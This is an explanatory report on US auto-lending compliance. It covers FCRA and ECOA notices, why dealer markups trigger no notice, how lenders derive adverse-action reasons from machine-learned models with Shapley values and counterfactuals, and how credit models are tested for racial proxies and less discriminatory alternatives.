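The FCRA provision that the Seventh Circuit quoted covers "any person" who takes adverse action based on a credit report, and it has no equivalent of Regulation B's multiple-creditor rule. Lenders A, B and C may therefore still owe a credit-report notice to the buyer who signed with lender E. That buyer would learn something about the credit score, but not why each lender refused. According to Auto Dealer Today, buyers can sue a dealer under ECOA for a missing notice but cannot bring a private suit under the FCRA.

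A second FCRA notice, the risk-based pricing notice, is for people who get credit but pay more because of their credit reports. *Duties of Creditors Regarding Risk-Based Pricing*, the Federal Trade Commission's rule for car dealers, requires it when a dealer, based at least partly on a credit report, provides credit on materially worse terms than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of its customers. For a car loan, the relevant term is the annual percentage rate.

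The dealer can compare each customer's rate with other customers' rates or use one of two shortcuts. It can find the credit score that about 40 percent of its borrowers exceed and notify everyone who scores below it. In the rule's example the cutoff is 720, so a buyer with a score of 700 gets a notice. It can also use price tiers. If a dealer offers rates of 8, 10, 12 and 14 percent, everyone who pays more than 8 percent gets a notice.

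The buyer must receive the notice before signing. It explains that a credit report influenced the terms, that people with better credit histories may get better terms, and how to obtain a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

The duty falls on the business to which the buyer first owes the debt, even if that business immediately assigns the contract, according to the CFPB's *§ 1022.75 Rules of construction*. In the usual installment sale that is the dealer, and the lender that buys the contract owes no such notice. In 2012 a federal judge upheld the FTC's position that it can require notices even from dealers that never order a credit report and leave that to the lender, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported.

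The Risk-Based Pricing Rule lets dealers give every applicant a credit score notice instead of working out which customers paid more. NADA's *A Dealer Guide to the Risk-Based Pricing Rule* says most covered dealers choose this option. The notice gives the buyer's score, the range of possible scores and a comparison with other consumers, but it does not show whether the buyer's interest rate is high.

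### Why a markup produces no notice

When a lender quotes the dealer a buy rate of 7 percent and the buyer signs at 9 percent, no one has refused the buyer credit under Regulation B. The lender approved the loan, and the buyer received the $30,000 over 72 months that they requested. Even if the buyer had asked for 7 percent and the manager had refused, the buyer accepted a counteroffer by signing at 9. The rule requiring notice when a creditor worsens the terms of an existing account does not apply either, because the buyer never had a loan at 7 percent.

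A markup could lead to an adverse action notice in one unusual case. Suppose a buyer formally applies for a loan at 7 percent, the lender approves it at that rate, the dealer refuses to go below 9, and the buyer leaves without a loan. The dealer set the terms the buyer rejected, so it would arguably owe a notice, and the accurate reason would be its own markup. The dealer might respond that bargaining over a rate is not part of an application, which Regulation B defines as a request made under the creditor's usual procedures. Even if the buyer won that argument, the notice would go to someone who had refused the markup, not to someone who paid it.

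The FCRA offers a slightly better argument. The Seventh Circuit noted that this law defines adverse action more broadly than ECOA and includes a catch-all for actions against a consumer's interests, although some lawyers think the catch-all does not apply to credit. A markup is against the buyer's interests, but the notice is due only if the dealer relied on a credit report, and the markup typically depends on the manager's guess about what the buyer will accept. The case for a notice would be stronger if the manager added two points because a low credit score suggested that the buyer had no other offers. Even then, the notice would cover the credit report and the score, not the size of the markup.

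The risk-based pricing notice comes closest, because the annual percentage rate includes the markup. Consider two buyers at a dealer that uses a cutoff score of 720:

| | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 780 | 690 |
| Buy rate | 6% | 7.5% |
| Dealer markup | 2 points | None |
| Contract rate | 8% | 7.5% |
| Risk-based pricing notice | No | Yes |

The first buyer pays more and gets no notice. If a dealer compared the two contract rates directly, it might have to notify the first buyer, but the required wording would attribute the higher rate to the buyer's credit report. That would be misleading, because this buyer has the better credit and the rate is higher only because of the markup.

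None of these notices has to state the buy rate, the markup or the dealer's share. A buyer who wants to know the markup has to ask, and the notice rules in ECOA and the FCRA do not require the dealer to answer.

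## Deriving accurate reasons from an opaque model

A lender that owes a refused buyer an adverse action notice has to give its reasons for the refusal. It can read those reasons from the points on a scorecard, but it has to derive them from a model with 500 trees and a thousand inputs, and different methods can give different reasons for the same buyer.

### What the reasons must say

As of December 2026, Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the buyer failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are not likely to help the applicant.

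The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the buyer, such as the commentary's example of the age of the automobile. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the buyer. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the buyer's was too short.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the buyer failed. If a knock-out rule caused the refusal, such as a ban on applicants with recent bankruptcies, the lender must name that factor. If the application passed the scoring model but an analyst refused it, the reasons must come from the analyst's review. If the score fell in a middle band between approval and refusal and an analyst refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

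The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that the notice duty is the same whatever technology a creditor uses, so a creditor may not use a model so opaque that the creditor cannot give specific and accurate reasons. An endnote added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that creditors must be able to validate them.

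Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a creditor breaks the rule if it ticks the nearest box on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons when that box is not the real reason, or if it gives a reason too vague to be informative. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

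The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency gave general grounds, such as a new policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces compliance burdens, and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". As NCLC (2025) pointed out, the CFPB did not criticize the content of any particular document, and the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change.

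Much of what the circulars said repeated text that still binds lenders. The warning against simply checking the closest reason on a sample form, for instance, comes from Regulation B's material on those forms. The main loss is their explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations. Failing to validate them does not in itself violate the notice rule, but sending inaccurate reasons does, and a lender that has never tested its method does not know whether its reasons are accurate.

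### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either from applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum or from all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

Suppose a buyer applies to the lender with the invented scorecard. The lender approves scores of 600 or more and refuses scores below 580. The buyer wants to borrow 125 percent of the car's value, would spend 12 percent of income on the payments, and has one recent late payment and three years of credit history. The buyer scores 555. The averages in the table are also invented.

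| Factor | Buyer's points | Average just above 600 | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 0 | 14 | 14 | 27 | 27 |
| Payment-to-income ratio | 20 | 17 | −3 | 21 | 1 |
| Late payments | 0 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 83 | 48 | 93 | 58 |

Late payments rank first when the applicant is compared with barely approved applicants, and the loan-to-value ratio ranks first when the applicant is compared with all applicants. Here the lender can name both factors, and the notice will be right either way. Regulation B does not require a ranking, although the FCRA requires its separate list of factors behind a credit score to be in order of importance. On a scorecard with 20 factors, the two comparisons could produce lists with different factors. The lender has to choose a comparison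 group even when anyone can read the model.

### Shapley values

Boosted trees have no table of points to compare, so the usual method is to use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using them to write refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent.

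The lender starts with an approved buyer for comparison. It replaces that buyer's inputs one at a time with the refused buyer's, and records how much the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is its size. The value v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the refused buyer's values and the rest have the approved buyer's.

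Take an invented model with three inputs. It returns the logarithm of the odds of default, which starts at −4.0 and rises by:

- 0.6 if the loan-to-value ratio is above 110 percent
- 0.4 if the credit history is under two years
- 0.8 if the buyer has a recent late payment
- a further 1.0 if the ratio is above 110 percent and the history is under two years

The lender refuses anyone who scores above −2.5, which corresponds to a 7.6 percent chance of default. The refused buyer has a ratio of 125 percent, one year of credit history and one late payment, and scores −1.2, a 23 percent chance of default. The approved buyer has a ratio of 95 percent, eight years of history and no late payments, and scores −4.0.

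| Inputs with the refused buyer's values | Log odds of default |
|---|---|
| None | −4.0 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | −3.4 |
| Credit history | −3.6 |
| Late payments | −3.2 |
| Loan-to-value ratio and credit history | −2.0 |
| Loan-to-value ratio and late payments | −2.6 |
| Credit history and late payments | −2.8 |
| All three | −1.2 |

The high loan-to-value ratio adds 0.6 when it goes in first or after the late payment only. It adds 1.6 when the short credit history is already there. With the weights from the formula, its contribution is

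0.6 ÷ 3 + 1.6 ÷ 6 + 0.6 ÷ 6 + 1.6 ÷ 3 = 1.1

The same calculation gives 0.9 for credit history and 0.8 for late payments. The three values add up to 2.8, the gap between the two buyers' scores. The method always accounts for the whole gap, but that does not show that the lender chose the right buyer for the comparison.

The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Three inputs need 8 runs of the model, 20 need about a million, and a thousand need too many to compute. Lenders therefore use shortcuts designed for tree-based models, estimate the average from a sample of orders, or group the inputs first.

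### Which approved buyers to compare with

Against other approved buyers, the same refusal has different reasons:

| Approved buyer | Log odds | Loan-to-value ratio | Credit history | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% ratio, 8 years of history, no late payments | −4.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 115% ratio, 6 years of history, one late payment | −2.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 100% ratio, 1 year of history, one late payment | −2.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

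The model and the refused buyer are the same in every row, but the reasons in the notice change with the buyer used for comparison. The notice would list all three factors, with the loan-to-value ratio first, if the comparison were with the strongest buyer. It would list only credit history if the comparison were with the buyer with six years of history, and only the loan-to-value ratio if it were with the buyer with one year.

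The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong profile, set at the favorable 75th percentile on each input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a comparison close to the approval line. A notice should explain why the lender refused the buyer instead of approving the loan, and the commentary's example uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A buyer who wants to qualify also needs to know what fell short of the approval standard, rather than how they differ from an excellent applicant.

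Their argument is sound, but it does not determine which barely approved buyers to use. The two in the table are both close to the approval line but lead to opposite notices. It is better to average over many such buyers. Averaging these two gives 0.8 for the loan-to-value ratio and 0.7 for credit history, so the notice would name both.

The choice of comparison group also matters with realistic numbers of applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records with known true default risk, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20 percent. They sorted the inputs into six groups, such as late payments and card debt, and compared each refused applicant with 50 barely approved ones. When they switched from a random 50 to the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, the top reason changed for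 32 percent of refusals. Errors in the trained model mattered much less, since its top reason matched the one from the true risk formula 93 percent of the time.

In one case, the applicant had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53 percent of a card limit of about $31,000. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 (a contribution can exceed the gap when other factors favor the applicant), and card debt contributed almost nothing. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average. Compared with that group, card debt contributed the most, 1.14, and the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

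Credit history also contributed 0.40 when measured against the random group, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated risk formula assigned lower risk to new credit files among people with high card use, and the trees learned this pattern. A real lender using such a model might have to give "length of credit history" as a reason to someone with a very long one. The reason would be accurate, but the buyer would probably think it was a mistake.

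When a lender makes a counteroffer, it should compare the buyer with people who narrowly qualified for the terms the buyer requested. Suppose a buyer asks for 7 percent and is offered 8.5 percent. On the invented scorecard, approval requires a score of 600 and a 7 percent rate requires 620. The lender should compare the buyer with people who scored just above 620, because a comparison with people just above 600 would explain why a loan was refused, not why the rate was higher.

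### Overlapping inputs and a thousand variables

The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but a notice based on Shapley values can do so. When a model has a dozen overlapping measures of late payment, Shapley values divide the effect of late payment among them. If a buyer's late payments add 1.2 to the log odds in total, each measure may get about 0.1. If four unrelated inputs contribute 0.3 each, a notice that lists the top four inputs will leave out late payments, which contributed four times as much as any input on the list.

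The solution is to group the inputs by meaning and treat each group as one factor. The lender has to do this before calculating the Shapley values, because adding up the separate values afterward can give a different answer. Suppose a model adds one point of risk only if three inputs are all bad, and two of them measure late payments. If the lender calculates a value for each input, each gets a third of a point, so late payments get two thirds in total. If the lender groups the two measures first, late payments and the remaining input get half a point each. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that the usual software for tree-based models calculates a value for each input, and that these values cannot in general be added up into group values.

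Grouping also avoids impossible records. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan amount divided by the car's value, so if the software replaces only the ratio, the model scores a loan that could not exist. Replacing all three together prevents that, although the result may still be unusual in other ways.

Some software instead fills in the inputs outside the set with values typical of people who match the buyer on the inputs in it. This keeps the records realistic, but it can attribute part of a score to an input the model does not use. If people with high card balances tend to pay late, learning that a buyer has high balances raises the expected risk score, even in a model that uses only late payments. A notice that gave card balances as a reason would break the commentary's rule that reasons relate only to factors actually scored.

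A lender with a thousand inputs therefore needs a fixed list that assigns each input to a group and each group to a phrase. If the groups are too broad, almost every notice will list "credit history". If they are too narrow, an important reason can be split into pieces that each rank too low to be listed. Suppose a group of inputs about the buyer's employer and education contributes 0.9 and four other groups contribute 0.4 each. The employer and education group ranks first, but if the lender divides it into three pieces of 0.3, none of them ranks in the top four. A lender that would rather not tell buyers that education counted against them has a motive to divide the groups this way, so it should choose the groups before it sees which reasons they produce, and record why it chose them.

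Even with a good group, the lender may still have to decide what to name as the reason. If the leading group contains the loan amount, the car's value and the ratio between them, the lender could say "loan amount too high for the value of the car", which covers all three and is specific enough for the buyer to act on.

### The smallest change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the refusal. In the three-input example, suppose the car is worth $24,000 and the buyer wants to borrow $30,000. A down payment of $3,600 would have brought the loan-to-value ratio to 110 percent and the log odds to −2.8, and the lender would have approved the loan. About another year of credit history would also have led to approval. Removing only the late payment would have brought the log odds to −2.0, which is still above the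 limit.

The lender can verify a counterfactual by running the model once on the changed application. This gives a stronger guarantee than a Shapley value does, and a counterfactual is more useful to a buyer who could raise $3,600. But a refusal usually has several counterfactuals, some of them impossible for the buyer, and the model may have changed by the time the buyer applies again. A counterfactual can also omit a principal reason. The late payment accounted for 0.8 of the 2.8-point gap with the strongest approved buyer, but no single-change counterfactual would include it.

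*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes principal reasons as less precise than counterfactuals because they come from law rather than computer science. Regulation B requires principal reasons, so a lender that gave only counterfactuals would risk noncompliance. A lender can add a counterfactual to a notice that already gives the principal reasons.

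Shapley values have the opposite weakness, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The method gives credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice listing two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had reported that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

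Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing only one would leave the penalty in place, so each factor would score zero although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason to question the Shapley ranking but do not provide a rule to replace it.

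Some evidence from outside credit scoring suggests that completeness matters as much as accuracy when a refusal has several causes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) analyzes 20,375 explanations that 20 language models gave for requests denied for more than one reason. Whether an explanation cited correct reasons did not help predict whether its advice would get the request approved (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). The share of the reasons it covered was a much better predictor (0.73). Lenders' notices are shorter and more standardized than these explanations, but a buyer who fixes the one problem on a notice can likewise be refused again for another.

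### Models that are readable by design

A lender can avoid much of this by using a model it can read directly. Scorecards are the oldest kind, but boosted trees can also be readable. If each tree can use only one input, the model is a sum of curves, one per input, and works like a scorecard with finer steps. If each tree can use two inputs, the model also contains a table for each pair, which a person can still inspect.

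A developer can also require that the estimated risk never rise as a credit history gets longer. This constraint would have prevented the odd reason in the simulation, but the model could not have used a pattern that predicted default in the simulated data.

With these models, the reasons come from the same numbers as the score, so there is no approximation to check. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) gives an example of how an approximation can go wrong. Its loan model converts exactly into a set of rules, so its developers could compare those rules with the output of Anchor, a tool that explains single decisions after the fact. Anchor's explanations included inputs that the model did not contain. A lender that copied them into a notice would have given the buyer a reason that played no part in the refusal. This was one case and one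 tool, and Shapley values calculated by replacing inputs cannot make that particular mistake, because changing an input the model does not use never changes the score.

A lender using a readable model still has to choose comparison buyers, as the scorecard example showed, and would still have to group the inputs if the model had 400 overlapping ones. A readable model may also be less accurate. The difference depends on the data, and the lender can measure it by fitting both kinds of model to the same past loans. If the two predict defaults about equally well, the opaque model saves little and makes every notice harder to defend.

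### Testing whether the reasons are right

In January 2025, the CFPB reported on examinations of auto lenders that used machine-learned scoring models. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, and they had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate their methods. The lenders then changed their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing.

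The CFPB found that these lenders could not have known whether any buyer had received a wrong reason, but it did not report that any had. It also did not say how many lenders were involved, and its reports use the plural even when a finding concerns only one.

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation accurate, which complicates validation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and proved that three widely used ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a notice for the three-input model had room for one reason. Under one criterion, the best reason is the factor that lowers risk most when replaced with the strongest approved buyer's value. That is the loan-to-value ratio, whose replacement lowers the log odds from −1.2 to −2.8. Under another, the best reason is the factor that keeps risk highest when all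 the others are replaced. That is late payments, which leave the log odds at −3.2, compared with −3.4 for the loan-to-value ratio.

For a refusal notice, replacing the named factors is the better test, because the buyer wants to know what stood in the way of approval. The lender should replace all the named factors together, so that it does not miss penalties that two factors share. A practical version could work as follows:

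1. Draw 1,000 recent refusals that the model made on score alone, with the reasons the lender actually sent.
2. For each one, draw 50 barely approved buyers whom the lender did not use to select the reasons.
3. Replace the inputs behind the named reasons with each approved buyer's values, leave the rest alone, and run the model again. Count the refusal as explained if most of the 50 runs end in approval.
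4. Repeat the test with the same number of groups drawn at random.

Suppose the named reasons explain 870 of the 1,000 refusals and random groups explain 210. The named reasons clearly reflect what mattered, but the other 130 refusals need a closer look. If the lender uses twelve groups and names four, there are 495 possible sets of four. Testing every set against 50 approved buyers takes 24,750 model runs per refusal, or about 3.2 million for all 130, which a computer can do easily. If another set would have led to approval, the lender's method probably missed a principal reason. If no set would have, the buyer had more than four serious problems, and the notice may still name the right ones.

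The lender can also test its method on refusals with a known cause. It takes approved applications and worsens a single factor in each until the model refuses, for example by raising the loan-to-value ratio to 140 percent. The altered factor should appear among the reasons almost every time. This test catches gross errors, such as a group of variables matched to the wrong reason, but not mistakes about refusals with several causes.

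A third check is whether the reasons stay stable when the comparison sample changes. The lender can select reasons for the same refusals using several different samples of barely approved buyers and count how often the list changes. Some change is inevitable, but if a third of buyers would get a different top reason from another random sample, the samples are too small or the groups overlap too much. The 32 percent in the simulation came from deliberately changing the kind of applicant used for comparison. A lender should choose the kind of applicant once and document the choice.

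When a test mixes two buyers' data, the model may be unreliable on combinations it has rarely seen. This was not a serious problem in the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, where the model's typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 on mixed records, about the same as the 0.23 to 0.30 on refused applicants' own records. The problem could be worse in real car-loan data, especially for buyers with little credit history, so a lender should report its results separately for them.

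Independent tests of the commercial tools are scarce. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, tested such tools with Stanford researchers in 2023, using yet other criteria for judging the reasons. The 2026 studies examined methods rather than products, and neither used auto loans. A lender that buys explanation software therefore has to run these tests on its own model and applicants, because a vendor's results on another lender's data are weak evidence of how the tool handles different inputs and groups.

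## Testing credit models for proxies and less discriminatory alternatives

A lender can give every refused buyer accurate reasons and still use a model that refuses Black buyers more often than its business requires. To detect this, the lender has to compare groups of applicants. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for it. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for fair lending, but methods varied widely. The interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule and left out smaller institutions.

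### Reviewing the inputs

Lenders usually start by rating the risk each model poses, and models that approve or price loans get the closest review. Reviewers remove prohibited bases and ask whether each remaining input has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Many keep a red list of inputs that developers may not use, a yellow list that needs more analysis and a green list of inputs that are easy to defend. At an auto lender, the loan-to-value ratio would probably be green, ZIP code yellow, and the buyer's preferred language red.

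Testing a credit model is manageable with 20 inputs but much harder with a thousand. In January 2025, the CFPB reported on auto lenders whose models sometimes had more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring. The lenders had no process for ensuring an adequate fair lending review before they selected inputs. They kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They also lacked clear business reasons for keeping inputs that their own analysis had identified as the best predictors of a prohibited basis.

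Examiners told the lenders to review inputs before using them and to look for less discriminatory models. The lenders proposed new policies, which the examiners were still reviewing. The CFPB did not report that any particular input was an illegal proxy.

### Does an input predict race?

An input can be related to race without being a proxy for it. Average income differs between racial groups, but income also helps predict whether a person of any race will repay. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the lending model of Upstart, an online platform that mainly arranges personal loans. The firm's 2024 report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, defines a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait.

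One way to apply this definition is to check whether the input still predicts default within each racial group. Suppose a lender is considering a flag for buyers from certain neighborhoods. Among its past borrowers, 800 of 1,000 Black borrowers and 200 of 2,000 white borrowers have the flag.

| Default rate | With the flag | Without the flag |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 9% | 5.5% |
| Black borrowers | 10% | 10% |
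| White borrowers | 5% | 5% |

The flag predicts default across all borrowers only because it separates Black borrowers from white ones. It does not predict default within either group, so the lender should drop it. If flagged borrowers had defaulted more often within both groups, the flag would help predict default apart from race, although it could still widen the approval gap.

Relman Colfax found inputs in Upstart's model that could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. The firm found no evidence that these inputs predicted repayment largely because of their link to age, so it did not classify them as close proxies. Upstart still agreed to cap more of its time-related inputs so that a very long history could not reveal an applicant's age.

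Checking inputs one at a time misses proxies that a model builds by combining them. Suppose a lender's applicants are all hospital or factory workers from the north or south of a state, and 40 percent of the applicants in each occupation and each region are Black. Among hospital workers in the north and factory workers in the south, 70 percent are Black, compared with 10 percent in the other two combinations. Neither occupation nor region alone predicts race, but a decision tree that uses both can separate the applicants who are more likely to be Black from those who are less likely. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not detect such combinations, so it could not rule out proxies in Upstart's model.

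A lender can look for combinations of inputs that act as proxies for race by training a second model to predict race from all the inputs. With a thousand inputs, that model will usually predict race fairly well, because many ordinary financial facts differ between groups. It is more useful to repeat the within-group comparison on each of the combinations that most affect the credit score.

### Comparing outcomes by group

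The next tests measure what the model does to each group. As with markups, an auto lender usually has to estimate race with BISG. The most common measure of approvals is the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares scores instead of decisions, so it does not depend on the approval cutoff:

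SMD = (average score of the protected group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of all scores

To judge whether a fairer model still does its job, lenders also need a measure of accuracy. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a loan that defaulted as riskier than one that did not:

AUC = pairs ranked correctly ÷ (number of defaulted loans × number of repaid loans)

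A pair with equal scores counts as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and is choosing between two models that would each approve 6,840 people at a cutoff score of 600.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 5,760 (72%) | 5,680 (71%) |
| Black applicants approved | 1,080 (54%) | 1,160 (58%) |
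| Approval gap | 18 points | 13 points |
| AIR | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Average score, white applicants | 647 | 644 |
| Average score, Black applicants | 608 | 616 |
| SMD | −0.49 | −0.35 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.778 |

Model B misorders two more pairs of loans in every thousand, but it approves 80 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones, which closes more than a quarter of the approval gap. The loss of accuracy might also cost the lender little. If model B's approved loans included seven more defaults at a loss of $10,000 each, the lender would lose about an extra $10 per loan it made.

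Relman Colfax recommended looking for an alternative whenever the AIR was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. Federal employment regulators developed a looser rule of thumb that uses 0.80. Model A falls short of both thresholds, while model B passes only the looser one. Lenders need the significance test because a low ratio among a few dozen applicants may be due to chance, and they need the threshold because, with a million applications, even a half-point gap would be statistically significant.

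The AIR can hide large differences in denial rates when a lender approves almost everyone. If it approves 97 percent of white applicants and 91 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is a reassuring 0.94, even though the lender refuses Black applicants three times as often. Auto lenders also have to decide how to count conditional approvals. If a lender approves Black buyers mostly on condition of a larger down payment and counts these as approvals, its ratio will overstate how well it treated those buyers.

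A lender can test the buy rate for disparities by comparing groups' average rates or using a standardized mean difference. Relman Colfax found some differences in Upstart's rates by race and sex, but none large enough under its thresholds to trigger a search for less discriminatory alternatives.

These ratios do not adjust for creditworthiness, and Relman Colfax noted in an earlier report that a disparity measured this way does not by itself show a violation. Some lenders therefore use a more forgiving test. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and treated the model as low risk if it did not widen the difference.

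That is a reasonable check for whether a model overstates a group's risk, but it is a poor substitute for the adverse impact ratio (AIR) because it treats past defaults as a neutral standard. In car lending, some borrowers may have defaulted because dealers charged them larger markups. The check also cannot show whether another model would predict default equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

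### How lenders generate alternatives

The oldest method is to remove one input, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy and the approval gap change. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about testing relied on it. It suits a scorecard with 20 inputs, where removing one can make a visible difference. In a model with a dozen overlapping measures of late payment, removing one changes neither accuracy nor the gap much, because the other eleven contain much of the same information. Several interviewees considered the method outdated for machine-learned models.

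A developer can instead penalize disparities while training the model:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

If λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model. The developer raises λ in steps, records the accuracy and the gap each time, and picks a point where the gap has fallen a lot and accuracy only a little. Training requires the known or estimated race of past applicants, but the finished model scores new applicants without it. A variant called adversarial debiasing uses a second model to find disparities in the first and feed back corrections. Upstart told Relman Colfax that it had adopted a version of this variant.

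The third method works because many different models can be almost equally accurate. A developer trains hundreds or thousands of them, changing the random starting point, the sample of past loans, the depth of the trees or the set of inputs. The lender discards models whose accuracy is more than, say, 1 or 2 percent below the best, then picks the one with the smallest gap. The lender uses race only in this final choice, not in training the models.

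Developers usually search for less discriminatory alternatives within one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different types, such as logistic regression and boosted trees, and illustrates this with mortgage data.

The best evidence that lenders miss available, less discriminatory alternatives comes from credit card lending. CFPB examiners found that card lenders' models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the lenders had not searched adequately for alternatives. The examiners then used free debiasing software to build their own models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

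The CFPB published no figures, so outsiders cannot judge what it meant by "meaningfully" or "comparable". It also told auto lenders to do their own searches but did not report building such models for them. Car loans differ from credit cards because the car's value affects both the risk of default and the lender's loss, but that difference does not make equally accurate models rare.

Lenders' internal rules often make it harder to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Many keep data on race away from the staff who build models, for fear that someone will use it in a model. A separate compliance team runs the tests and may not be allowed to share the results. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers a tool that reported a model's disparities but limited how often they could use it, because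 with 150 runs they could have worked out the demographic information the tool was meant to hide.

### What a search can establish

A successful search is easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one. If a lender trains 500 models and none narrows the gap, a better one may still exist among those it did not train. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can sometimes rule this out. It treats the search as an exact optimization problem:

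minimize the gap between groups, subject to
- refusing no larger a share of the people who would repay
- approving no larger a share of the people who would default

The two limits protect the lender better than a single measure of overall accuracy would. If three good loans make up for one default, a model that approves one more defaulter and one more good borrower makes as many correct decisions as before but earns less. The software either finds the model with the smallest gap or proves that no model within the limits can do better.

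Gillis and colleagues ran 18 searches for less discriminatory alternatives on three public datasets, starting from logistic regressions and random forests. In one search on credit data, the original model's rate of wrongly refusing people was 13.9 percentage points higher for those with thin credit files than for others. The alternative model reduced that difference to 3.3 points. In 15 of the 18 searches, the improvement persisted on data the search had not used.

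The proof that no alternative exists covers only linear models, which resemble scorecards, so a lender that uses boosted trees could not rely on it to show that no better set of trees exists. Some of the improvements also look implausibly large. In the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 people, several alternatives refused nobody who would have repaid, while the original models refused 16 to 52 percent of such people. The search used only about 200 of these records, so the alternatives probably fit quirks in them.

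Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that someone with enough data can always construct a rule that outperforms the lender's model on past applications. For example, the rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and everyone who has applied since the model's launch. It would have perfect accuracy on the old loans and no approval gap among the new applicants, but would be useless for deciding the next application. A court therefore has to ask how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants. That depends partly on how complex the alternative is and how much data supports it, so no single number can settle the question.

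Hindsight creates a similar problem. Suppose two models looked identical when the lender chose between them, but a year of applications then showed that the rejected one would have had a smaller gap. The lender would have good reason to switch, but the new data would be poor evidence that it had done anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available before launch and using all the data to decide what the lender should do next.

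They also answer a defense lenders might raise, that any accurate model must produce a gap if groups repay at different rates. Suppose 95 percent of 8,000 white applicants and 90 percent of 2,000 Black applicants would repay. A perfect model would approve applicants at those rates, leaving a gap of 5 percentage points. Closing the gap would mean refusing 400 white applicants who would repay or approving 100 Black applicants who would not.

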